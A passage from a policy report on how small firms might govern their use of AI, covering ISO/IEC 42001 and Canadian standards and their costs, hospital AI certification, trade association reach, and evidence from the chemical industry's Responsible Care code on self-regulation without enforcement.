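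Like ISO 27001, the standard covers management, not the quality of the product. It sets no minimum accuracy for a chatbot and doesn't ban any use of AI. An agency whose chatbot sometimes quotes the wrong rent can keep its certificate, provided it has a sound method for noticing and correcting such errors.

The standard may apply to firms of every size, but members of the committee behind it saw a need for something simpler. Blais's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI management system* presents a practical guide to the standard for micro, small and medium-sized firms. The guide summarises the requirements without changing them and advises small firms on how to carry them out.

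Canada instead wrote a standard for smaller organisations from the start. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024), or CAN/DGSI 101:2025, is for organisations that typically have fewer than 500 employees. It sets "minimum requirements for incorporating ethics in the design and use of artificial intelligence" and covers machine learning used for automated decisions, generative AI, and tools that a firm buys for internal use.

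That last point makes the standard relevant to small deployers, although its limit of 500 employees is twice the OECD's and includes organisations with their own legal and IT departments. The institute aligned the standard with the OECD's AI principles, NIST's framework and the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions. The directive binds federal departments and scales its safeguards to four levels of impact. This approach would suit a small firm that mostly uses AI in minor ways.

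The Canadian standard is also older than its number suggests. Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019) reports that the first edition, which covered automated decision systems, took a year and more than 100 experts to develop. The current edition came out on 31 December 2024. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026) lists it as under maintenance from 23 June 2026, with a stage code that means "due for revision" in ISO's system. A firm that adopts the standard now can expect its requirements to change.

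### What certification costs

A firm can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate by buying the text for 225 Swiss francs and putting in its own time. Certification takes two audits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. An accredited certification body first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then examines how well it works in practice. The second audit matters most for detecting symbolic adoption, because a firm that has written policies but hasn't put them into practice ought to fail it.

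CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* estimates that most small and medium-sized organisations spend $15,000 to $60,000 on their first certification. This includes preparation and an audit fee of $5,000 to $25,000, which CertPro attributes to the certification body BSI. Elevate Consult gives $25,000 to $50,000 for BSI and its competitor DNV, and $20,000 to $40,000 for the first year's audits by Schellman, an American certification body. Both sources are compliance businesses, and their ranges for BSI overlap only at $25,000. The costs recur because certificates usually last three years and require a lighter audit every year.

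In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) report a surge of interest in certification over the past year, but they work for Schellman, which sells certification audits.

The Canadian check is far cheaper. The Digital Governance Council's *AIReady Validation and Verification to CAN/DGSI 101* offers an independent review or audit for $250 to $750, probably in Canadian dollars. A firm can choose validation, generally a check on its plans, or verification, generally a check on what it already does. If it succeeds, it receives a statement and a trustmark to display. For the 12-person letting agency, $750 would be about $63 per employee, compared with $1,250 per employee at the bottom of CertPro's range.

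At $750, the check cannot go very deep. If an auditor's time costs $150 an hour, the fee pays for five hours, which may be enough for a firm with one chatbot. Elevate Consult estimates that the document review alone for ISO/IEC 42001 takes two days or more, even for a very small company. *AI Ready Validation and Verification Program*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the council as a member-driven non-profit. The institute that wrote the standard is part of the council, so the same organisation sets the requirements and charges for checking them.

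### Hospitals and their accreditors

Health care, unlike advertising, has bodies that already inspect their members. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and accredited hospitals can generally take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, without a separate routine government inspection. Losing accreditation could therefore put a large share of a hospital's income at risk.

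In June 2025, the Joint Commission began a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). They released their first joint guidance in September, covering governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and the confidential reporting of safety events. The trade magazine 24x7 (2025) reported that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, wanted the guidance to be usable in hospitals "no matter their resource level".

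In June 2026, CHAI released detailed AI governance playbooks, and the Joint Commission opened a certification programme a week later (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The playbooks cover oversight committees, risk assessment and the supervision of vendors, among other subjects, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). The certification is voluntary and builds on the September guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

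The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the certification for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Healthcare Innovation gives a narrower list: hospitals, health systems and critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals with no more than 25 inpatient beds. Under that list, a rural clinic would qualify only as part of a larger system.

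Certification gives a critical access hospital an outside check by an organisation that knows how hospitals work, but it doesn't yet add much pressure. A hospital that ignores the AI programme keeps its accreditation, and some rural hospitals don't need the Joint Commission at all because state inspectors can approve them for Medicare. The Joint Commission could add pressure by moving AI requirements into its accreditation standards, but only for the hospitals it accredits.

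Certification also does not help a small hospital choose its software. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the programme assesses how an organisation governs and monitors AI and does not validate individual products. A large hospital system has data scientists who can test a tool on its own patients, but a 25-bed hospital probably has none and, like a small employer checking for bias, may have too few cases for a reliable test. It would gain more from shared test results than from certification of its AI governance.

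In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian Health, a large system in New Jersey, was the first organisation to earn the certificate. Its medical informatics chief said that it had been refining its AI governance for years. Its success shows that a well-prepared system can pass, but does not show whether a rural hospital that starts with no AI policy could.

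The American College of Radiology, a professional body that already accredits imaging facilities, will also accredit their use of AI by assessing how they govern, deploy and monitor it, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. The programme will start with ten pilot sites in 2027. A programme for one specialty can concentrate on the few kinds of tool its members use, which should make monitoring easier to specify than in a programme for whole hospitals.

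Bar associations have taken a simpler course and applied lawyers' existing duties, such as confidentiality, to the use of AI.

### Where the guidance comes from

None of the industry bodies described here started mainly from frontier-level guidance. The Advertising Association began with principles that two other advertising bodies, the IPA and ISBA, published in 2023, and with British law on data protection, equality, consumers and copyright. The Joint Commission and CHAI drew on health-care standards, and the Cyber Readiness Institute on ordinary cybersecurity. The two formal standards draw on ISO's general model for management systems and on public frameworks for AI of every kind. The Chamber's hiring guide relies mainly on LinkedIn, the payroll company ADP and the job site Indeed, and doesn't start from laboratory guidance or employment law.

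Industry associations have mostly extended their trade's existing rules to AI. This works well for data leaks and unfair hiring, because firms already had duties of confidentiality and fairness. It works less well for AI agents, since advertising codes and employment law don't specify which records a program may delete. Principles for the developers of advanced models have reached small firms more directly through ISED and CSET, which are not industry bodies, than through associations.

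| Instrument | Date | Tailoring to size | Checks | Penalties | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Association, full guide | February 2026 | Some training advice for smaller organisations | None | None; the ASA enforces its own codes | Free |
| Advertising Association, small-firm version | February 2026 | Six of the eight principles, with few instructions | None | None; the ASA enforces its own codes | Free |
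| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, hiring guide | 2026 | Written for small businesses | None | None | Free |
| Cyber Readiness Institute, generative AI guide | February 2026 | Written for small and medium-sized businesses | Questions for the owner to answer | None from the institute; employers may discipline staff | Free |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Same requirements for every size, with a guide for small firms | Optional audit in two stages | Loss of the certificate | 225 Swiss francs for the text; about $15,000 to $60,000 for a first certification |
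| CAN/DGSI 101:2025 | December 2024 | Written for organisations with fewer than 500 staff | Optional review or audit | No trustmark | $250 to $750 for the check |
| Joint Commission and CHAI, guidance and certification | September 2025 and June 2026 | Intended for large and small hospitals | Optional certification of governance | No certificate; accreditation unaffected | – |
| American College of Radiology, AI accreditation | Pilot in 2027 | – | Assessment of each facility | – | – |

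## Does the advice reach small firms?

Many small firms belong to no industry association, so they may never see the guides that associations publish. Those that want advice on technology mostly ask a consultant or an IT supplier.

### Who belongs to an association

Membership rises steeply with firm size. Battisti and Perry, in *Small Enterprise Affiliations To Business Associations and the Collective Action Problem Revisited*, analysed a 2010 postal survey of 1,838 New Zealand firms with fewer than 100 staff. Among firms with up to five staff, 46.5% belonged to a trade association, a chamber of commerce or an employers' association, compared with 74.9% of firms with 6 to 49 staff and 89.2% of those with 50 to 99. Overall, 60.4% were members, but the survey oversampled larger firms, so the national rate was probably closer to the smallest firms' 46.5%.

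Small firms appear less likely to join trade associations in Britain than in the United States. Enterprise Nation, a British network for small businesses, surveyed 1,200 companies and found that three quarters belonged to no trade or professional body, according to Bdaily's *Small firms under-represented in business groups* (2013). Cost put off 64% of respondents, 40% saw no benefit in joining, and 18% thought that no group represented their type of business. Lawn & Landscape's *Trade Associations Keep Growing*, an undated article in a magazine for landscapers, cites an NFIB survey in which nearly 60% of American small-business owners belonged to at least one trade organisation.

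The three surveys suggest that somewhere between a quarter and three fifths of small firms belong to an association, with the smallest firms towards the lower end. None of the surveys gives a current rate, and both NFIB and Enterprise Nation recruit small firms themselves. Membership also varies by trade. Battisti and Perry note that it can fall to a third or less of eligible firms in restaurants, retailing and building, where small firms are most numerous.

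In New Zealand, association members were larger than non-members, more often based in cities, more likely to sell to national or foreign markets, and more likely to have introduced a new product or process in the past year. Associations therefore tend to miss firms that are smaller, more local and slower to change. AI use also rises with firm size, so membership is probably higher among small firms that use AI than among small firms in general.

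Thirty-eight percent of the New Zealand non-members had belonged to an association within the past five years. Association executives report that shops, restaurants and builders often join to get help with a problem and leave once they have it.

### Where firms get technical advice

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison for AI because in both cases an owner with no technical training has to decide whose advice to trust. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), covers 2,112 businesses. The research company Ipsos selected them at random and interviewed them between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. The survey leaves out sole traders and firms with no IT or online presence. Ipsos asked half the sample about outside guidance, and DSIT's technical report gives a margin of error of up to 3.8 percentage points for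 that half.

In the 2026 survey, 44% of businesses had looked for outside guidance on cybersecurity in the past year. The share was 41% among firms with up to nine staff, 58% among those with 10 to 49, and 71% among those with 50 to 249. The table compares these results with four earlier reports: *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2017*, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2020*, *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* and *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*. The first two came from DCMS, the culture and digital department that then ran the survey.

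| Share of all businesses | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for outside guidance | 58% | 54% | 49% | 42% | 44% |
| Named consultants or IT suppliers | 32% | 27% | 21% | 25% | 27% |
| Named online searches | 10% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Named government or public bodies | 4% | 6% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Named trade associations | 3% | 4% | – | – | – |

The last three reports list only the most common sources, and trade associations are not among them. The lowest figure in the 2026 list is 4%, so associations probably stood at 4% or less. Even in 2020, the number of firms that named an association was about 7% of the number that had looked for guidance. Medium-sized firms used associations more (8% in 2017), as did firms in finance (8%) and in information, communications and utilities (11%).

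The survey probably understates what associations do. Interviewers ask about sources without offering a list, and people forget some of them. In 2026, only 1% of businesses named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, yet 30% recognised the government's Cyber Aware campaign when an interviewer mentioned it. The question is also about advice that firms looked for, which leaves out advice that arrives unrequested, such as an association's newsletter. In 2017, some firms told interviewers they didn't search for guidance because they expected their trade association or regulator to alert them to anything important.

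Small firms use associations more for general business advice than for cybersecurity. A Scottish Government survey found that 26% of small and medium-sized employers had taken outside advice in the past year. Of those, 37% had asked an accountant, 31% a consultant or general business adviser, 21% a business network or trade association, and no more than 5% a government source. That 21% is three times the share in cybersecurity, but it amounts to only 5% or 6% of all these employers, because most took no advice. Across Britain, a quarter of small and medium-sized firms took outside advice in 2024, mostly on finance, growth and the law, according to Enterprise Nation's *Ten years of tracking the UK's small businesses*.

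Advice on AI could follow either pattern. Associations are used to answering questions like whether a hiring tool is lawful, but an owner who wants to know whether a chatbot stores what staff type into it would more naturally ask the IT supplier. Many firms could use help from one or the other. In DSIT's 2026 survey, only 24% of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had any practices for managing its cybersecurity risks.

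### How many firms act on a guide?

An association's guide may fail to change what a small firm does for several reasons. The firm may not be a member. If it is, it may never notice the guide, notice it but not read it, or read it and do nothing. The membership surveys cover the first reason, and the British cybersecurity survey gives a rough idea of the others.

The NCSC publishes a free *Small Business Guide* that covers basic precautions. Among firms with fewer than 50 staff, 16% had heard of it in 2020 and 13% in 2026. Among firms with up to nine staff that recalled any government guidance on cybersecurity, 36% said they had changed something as a result. The 36% is a share of all the firms that recalled guidance, including any that hadn't read it, so the calculation below has no separate step for reading.

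The table shows how many of 1,000 very small firms remain after each loss. It is an illustration, because it applies figures for government guidance to an association's guide. Two rows use an assumed figure of 50% for the firms that notice the guide, since members may pay more attention to their own association than small firms pay to the NCSC.

| Membership rate | Members who notice the guide | Members | Notice the guide | Change something |
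|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.5% (New Zealand) | 50% (assumed) | 465 | 233 | 84 |
| 46.5% (New Zealand) | 13% (as for the NCSC guide) | 465 | 60 | 22 |
| 25% (Britain) | 50% (assumed) | 250 | 125 | 45 |
| 25% (Britain) | 13% (as for the NCSC guide) | 250 | 33 | 12 |

On these figures, a guide would lead between 1% and 8% of the smallest firms to change something. In a trade with 20,000 very small firms, that is about 240 to 1,700 firms. The true share could be higher, since firms that join an association may also be more likely to read its advice and act on it. It could also be lower, because firms reported their own changes and any change counted, including new antivirus software. Even 240 firms might justify a guide that took a few weeks to produce, but in that case nearly all firms in the trade would change nothing.

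If only 13% of members notice a guide, the other 87% can't act on it. An association would therefore gain most by getting the guide noticed, although the government's experience suggests that wider awareness doesn't always lead to more action. In 2023, 41% of businesses recalled some government guidance on cybersecurity and 54% of those changed something, or about 22% of all businesses. In 2026, 58% recalled some and 38% of those changed something, which is again about 22% of all businesses. Some of the rise in recall may be due to two new codes of practice the government issued in between.

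DCMS's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018) reports several reasons firms gave in interviews for not looking for cybersecurity advice. The person who looked after cybersecurity often had another job and no time to spare. People without technical knowledge didn't know where to start or couldn't judge whether a source was trustworthy. Some expected their IT supplier to tell them what they needed to know, and others thought the subject was common sense. A shorter guide would help people who lack time, but it wouldn't help an owner who sees no need to learn about the subject.

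### Do associations have the expertise?

Most associations are themselves very small. Cause IQ's *Trade / professional associations and chambers of commerce*, a directory from a company that sells data on non-profits, lists 42,648 in the United States and gives staff numbers for about 15,400. Of those 15,400, 42% have no employees and another 45% have between one and ten. Average revenue across all the associations listed is about $840,000 a year, but very large ones such as the American Medical Association raise that figure. The typical association, like its members, is therefore unlikely to employ an AI specialist.

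The way associations fund themselves makes this worse. When an association wins a change in the law, every firm in the trade benefits, including non-members. Associations therefore add members-only services, such as individual advice, to give firms a reason to join. Battisti and Perry describe how this can leave an association in a "low capacity, low service" trap, with a few staff spread across too many services to do any well.

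If an association publishes its AI guide free, as the Advertising Association did, non-members can use it but have no new reason to join. If only members can read the guide, it may attract subscriptions but will miss at least half of the smallest firms. Individual advice might attract more members, since New Zealand firms said it would interest them in membership more than extra networking would. But answering each member's questions about AI takes far more staff time than writing one guide.

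The expertise an association needs depends on what it tries to do. CSET's five first steps are already written for small organisations, and a trade body could add examples from florists' or dentists' work without knowing much about AI. Keeping the guide up to date would be harder, since somebody has to notice when a common booking tool gets an agent that can send emails. Testing suppliers' products, which would help small firms most, requires specialists. An association with five staff would have to borrow them from its larger members or from suppliers, who may not want every result published.

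### What associations offer that other advisers don't

Small firms' complaints about official guidance suggest a role for associations. In 2018, businesses and charities wanted short guidance in plain English, and many wanted it aimed at organisations of their size and sector. In the 2026 survey, smaller businesses still told interviewers that guidance seemed to be written for larger ones. One owner wanted "a really simple, 'this is what you need to think about'" guide. A letting agents' association knows what its members keep in their files and which software they use, so it can give more specific advice than a government guide written for every business.

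Trust is another advantage of associations. In 2017, firms without IT staff said they struggled to judge security companies trying to sell to them and wanted to know what questions to ask. An association that sells no software can supply those questions. Government has less of an advantage here than might be expected, because some businesses in 2026 doubted that messages sent in its name were genuine.

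Members also learn from each other. In Battisti and Perry's New Zealand survey, this was the most common reason for joining a trade association, and the benefit members reported most often was better awareness of issues in their industry. A florist may take more notice of another florist whose chatbot quoted the wrong price than of a written guide. Trade associations were also better than chambers of commerce at recruiting firms with up to five staff and those serving a local market. Battisti and Perry caution that the survey cannot show whether membership improves a firm, because firms choose whether to join.

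Advice can also reach firms that never join an association. Trade magazines carry some of it, as 24x7 did when it reported on the Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals. Accountants and IT suppliers probably carry more. In the 2020 interviews, several firms said their accountant had raised cybersecurity during an audit or a board meeting, and DCMS suggested using firms' regular conversations with accountants, banks and insurance brokers to introduce official guidance. An accountants' association may therefore be the one best placed to influence a small firm such as a florist.

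IT suppliers can protect small firms directly as well as pass on advice. In 2026, 44% of British firms with up to nine staff had an outside cybersecurity provider, up from 39% a year earlier. A supplier that restricts what a client's AI agent can access protects the client even if the owner never reads a guide. A trade body for IT suppliers could therefore avoid most of the losses in the table by persuading its members to set up AI tools safely.

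However, the 2023 survey's interviewers noticed that some small firms had handed cybersecurity entirely to a contractor, and their managers had stopped trying to understand it. Doing the same with AI would leave the most ordinary risk uncovered, because an IT supplier can set permissions but isn't in the office when a bookkeeper decides what to paste into a chatbot.

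## Do association codes change behaviour when nothing enforces them?

An association can get every member to adopt its code by making adoption a condition of membership. The American chemical industry's association did this in 1989 with Responsible Care, a voluntary code. For more than a decade, it neither required outside checks nor expelled anyone for ignoring the code. Researchers have since compared members with non-members on pollution, accidents and share prices, so the code is a good test of whether firms act on commitments that nobody enforces.

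### A code for a distrusted industry

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000. The chemical industry was already losing public support in the United States. The share of people there with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

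No company could repair the industry's damaged reputation alone. When Dow Canada measured opinion at different distances from its plants, it found that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry's reputation. Von Knebel gives this example in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards.

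Canada's chemical association developed the programme, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, brought it to the United States. The US association's members, about 180 firms, accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialists but set no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each firm decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

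Every year, each member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant saw individual firms' results at first. In 1996 the association began naming lagging firms to a board committee, and board members and staff then urged those firms to do more. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it never did. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

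### Why such a code might work or fail

Some scholars expect members to influence each other enough to make formal penalties unnecessary. A chief executive whose firm lags behind may be ashamed to admit it in front of competitors. Managers may also absorb the code's values, for instance by coming to see their neighbours' concerns as part of their job. Firms can also copy each other's methods at the association's workshops, especially methods that save money. On this view, the worst performers should improve most, because they have the most to learn and do the most damage to the industry's reputation.

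Other scholars, including many economists, expect the code to fail without penalties. Firms with poor records join because membership makes them look like everyone else, which is adverse selection. Once they join, they face less outside pressure and put in less effort, which is moral hazard. Membership also protects a firm that has a spill, because the firm can argue that it followed accepted practice. This protection lasts only while outsiders cannot easily see how each member performs.

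Firms that stay out can also benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why the programme could survive despite these problems. Companies such as Dow and DuPont have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they keep up their efforts even when others don't, and those efforts make membership valuable to the laggards.

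### Members did not cut pollution faster

American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987, and the figures are public. King and Lenox used these figures to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. But large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its industry and year, and compared this with what it did emit:

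relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and industry

Suppose paint factories with 200 staff normally emit 50,000 toxicity-weighted pounds a year. A factory that size has positive relative emissions if it emits 60,000 and negative if it emits 40,000. King and Lenox put the differences between actual and normal emissions on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight. Because they predicted normal emissions separately for each year, a factory could cut its emissions and still get a worse score if similar factories cut theirs faster.

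In 1990, members were dirtier than non-members for their size and industry. Most had belonged to the association before the code existed, so they can't have joined to use the code to make themselves look cleaner. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test of adverse selection, and they too were dirtier than non-members. Members may also have appeared dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

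King and Lenox then tested whether members improved faster than non-members. In a model that allowed for differences in size, visibility and starting emissions, members' relative emissions improved more slowly. The difference was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. In this model, a lasting difference between firms, such as older equipment, can look like an effect of the code.

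A fixed-effects model avoids that mistake by comparing each firm with itself over time. In this model the effect was no longer statistically significant, but it could be estimated only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The estimated firm-level harm was larger, at 0.070 points a year, but its standard error had nearly tripled. King and Lenox therefore had weak evidence that membership slowed improvement and no evidence that it helped.

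King and Lenox's comparison of the years before and after 1990 is more informative. Before the code, members and non-members were cutting their total emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members, and the difference remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have used up their easy reductions sooner.

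The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. An association could have wrongly credited its code with such a fall, and the error is visible only when members are compared with non-members.

But if the firms that joined found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have improved slowly with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

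In the economists' example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its plant in Louisiana into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey would not directly change emissions in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant then became cleaner, they could attribute the improvement to the programme. This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and also installs it in Louisiana. Their statistical tests found no sign of such a problem, though no test can rule it out. For firms with only one plant, they relied on other factors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code began.

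Membership appeared to raise air pollution per employee by more than a fifth without this correction, but the estimated rise was only 3% to 5%, and not statistically significant, with it. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Some versions of the analysis showed rises of 7% to 9% in particular periods, but these were significant only by a lenient test.

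The version that the two economists published in 2013 reports a much larger effect. Using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so a rise of that size would have cancelled about four years of cuts. The estimate tripled between the two versions, which suggests that it depends heavily on the data and methods, so 15.9% should not be treated as precise. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

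### Accidents and share prices

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years, before the association required outside checks. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting level. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

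A code without penalties may have reduced accidents but not pollution because firms themselves bear much of the damage from accidents. An explosion can kill employees, destroy equipment and stop production. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put accident losses in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Legal emissions from a chimney cost the firm little, and most of the harm falls on its neighbours. Managers may also have given more attention to the code's safety practices because the industry wrote the code in response to Bhopal.

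Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized members in 1995 that also suggest uneven effects. Managers at some firms said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others described "a whole new way of thinking". Nearly all the firms did more to involve their employees in community relations. All 16 had also begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that did not meet the code's criteria. Firms apparently found it easier to demand better practice from carriers and distributors than to change their own plants.

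The code also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how other chemical firms' share prices moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible.

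The improvement came because accidents at members' plants did less damage to other firms' share prices than before. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so firms could gain from the programme without joining it. Barnett and King attribute the change mainly to better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. Investors may also have noticed that members were having fewer accidents, and we cannot separate the two explanations using share prices.

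A chemical association can count calmer investors and neighbours as a success even if its members' pollution falls no faster. A fishing community is different because it has to protect the fish as well as its shared reputation.

### Codes with checks and penalties

Other American associations wrote environmental codes in the 1990s and enforced them to different degrees. The table follows Nash's account of four codes as they stood around 2000.

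| Industry and code | Required for membership | Outside checks | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturers: Responsible Care | Yes | Optional; about half of members had one | Disclosure to other members |
| Chemical distributors: Responsible Distribution Process | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Forestry and paper: Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
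| Textiles: Encouraging Environmental Excellence | No; about a third of members took part | None | None |

The chemical distributors enforced their code most strictly. Their association suspended several firms that missed the deadline for their first self-assessments, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It expelled three others in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and later nine more for refusing site inspections. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept this, because the chemical manufacturers that supplied them were already demanding audits and a single inspection could replace several. But Nash gives no example of the association expelling a firm for failing a check rather than refusing one.

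Lenox and Nash compared four association programmes using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. This fits the theory that penalties prevent adverse selection, but four programmes in different industries are too few to establish it. The study also compared which firms joined, so it doesn't show whether expulsions made the remaining members cleaner.

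Nuclear power is the best-known case of self-regulation with a serious threat behind it. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its founding chairman said that each company with a nuclear licence was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at one plant would affect them all. INPO assesses its members' plants. It has twice given its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which then carried out its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

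The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept this judgement and suggest that INPO succeeded because of the regulator's power. But nuclear power also had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. Any of these differences could have helped, so INPO's record shows that self-regulation can work under favourable conditions, but not which condition mattered most.

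### Responsible Care after outside checks began

The chemical industry eventually tried outside checks too. In October 2002, the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, told Duke University's student newspaper that the association was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). By then the association had replaced its six codes with a single management system, and it later required third-party certification. Independent auditors began work in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

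The certificate covers a firm's management system, not its results (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001. In the final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory, and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions.

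Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies tested for an effect in several ways and did not find one, though they could have missed a small benefit.

Several things may explain these results. A firm can have an excellent system for reviewing its goals and still set easy ones. The association also had no record of expelling members, so firms may not have feared a poor audit. And the programme had less left to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

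King later became more optimistic about the programme. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he said that the industry had at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then responded constructively, and that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect. He cited a 2005 article which found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. But that article was published in the year certification began, so it provides little evidence of what certification achieved. The two later studies provide better evidence, and they give little reason to expect that adding an auditor will make a weak code effective.

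### What carries over to small firms that use AI

Responsible Care's members were mostly much larger than a letting agency or a florist. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, members' plants had 264 employees on average, compared with 102 at other plants, and members usually owned several plants. Such firms could send an environmental manager to a workshop and apply what the manager learned. Large members also helped smaller ones, according to von Knebel, by setting up ways to pass on their knowledge. In many trades, an AI code would have no large member like Dow, so the other members might have nobody to copy.

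It is also much harder to observe how firms use AI. Chemical plants had to publish their emissions, yet pressure from other members did not make them cut pollution faster. No public register records what a bookkeeper pastes into a chatbot or how many good applicants a hiring tool rejects. An association could ask its members, but it would get self-assessments like those the chemical firms filed. Researchers would struggle to tell whether the code had worked. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

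Small firms that use AI have less of a shared reputation to protect than the chemical and nuclear industries had. If one florist's chatbot quotes the wrong price, customers are unlikely to stop trusting other florists, so an association of florists has less reason to police its members. That reason may be stronger in trades the public already distrusts. A newspaper story about one letting agency whose software rejected tenants unfairly could damage the reputation of other agencies, much as an accident at one chemical plant damaged that of other chemical companies.

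A weaker shared reputation also reduces the risk of adverse selection and moral hazard, which arise when firms can use membership to hide poor practice. A free guide that anyone can download does not give them that opportunity, so it is more likely to be ignored than abused. The risk returns if the association awards a badge, because customers may take it as proof of careful practice and stop asking questions. Firms with the worst practices would then benefit most from the badge. An association that cannot check how its members use AI would do better to publish advice without one.

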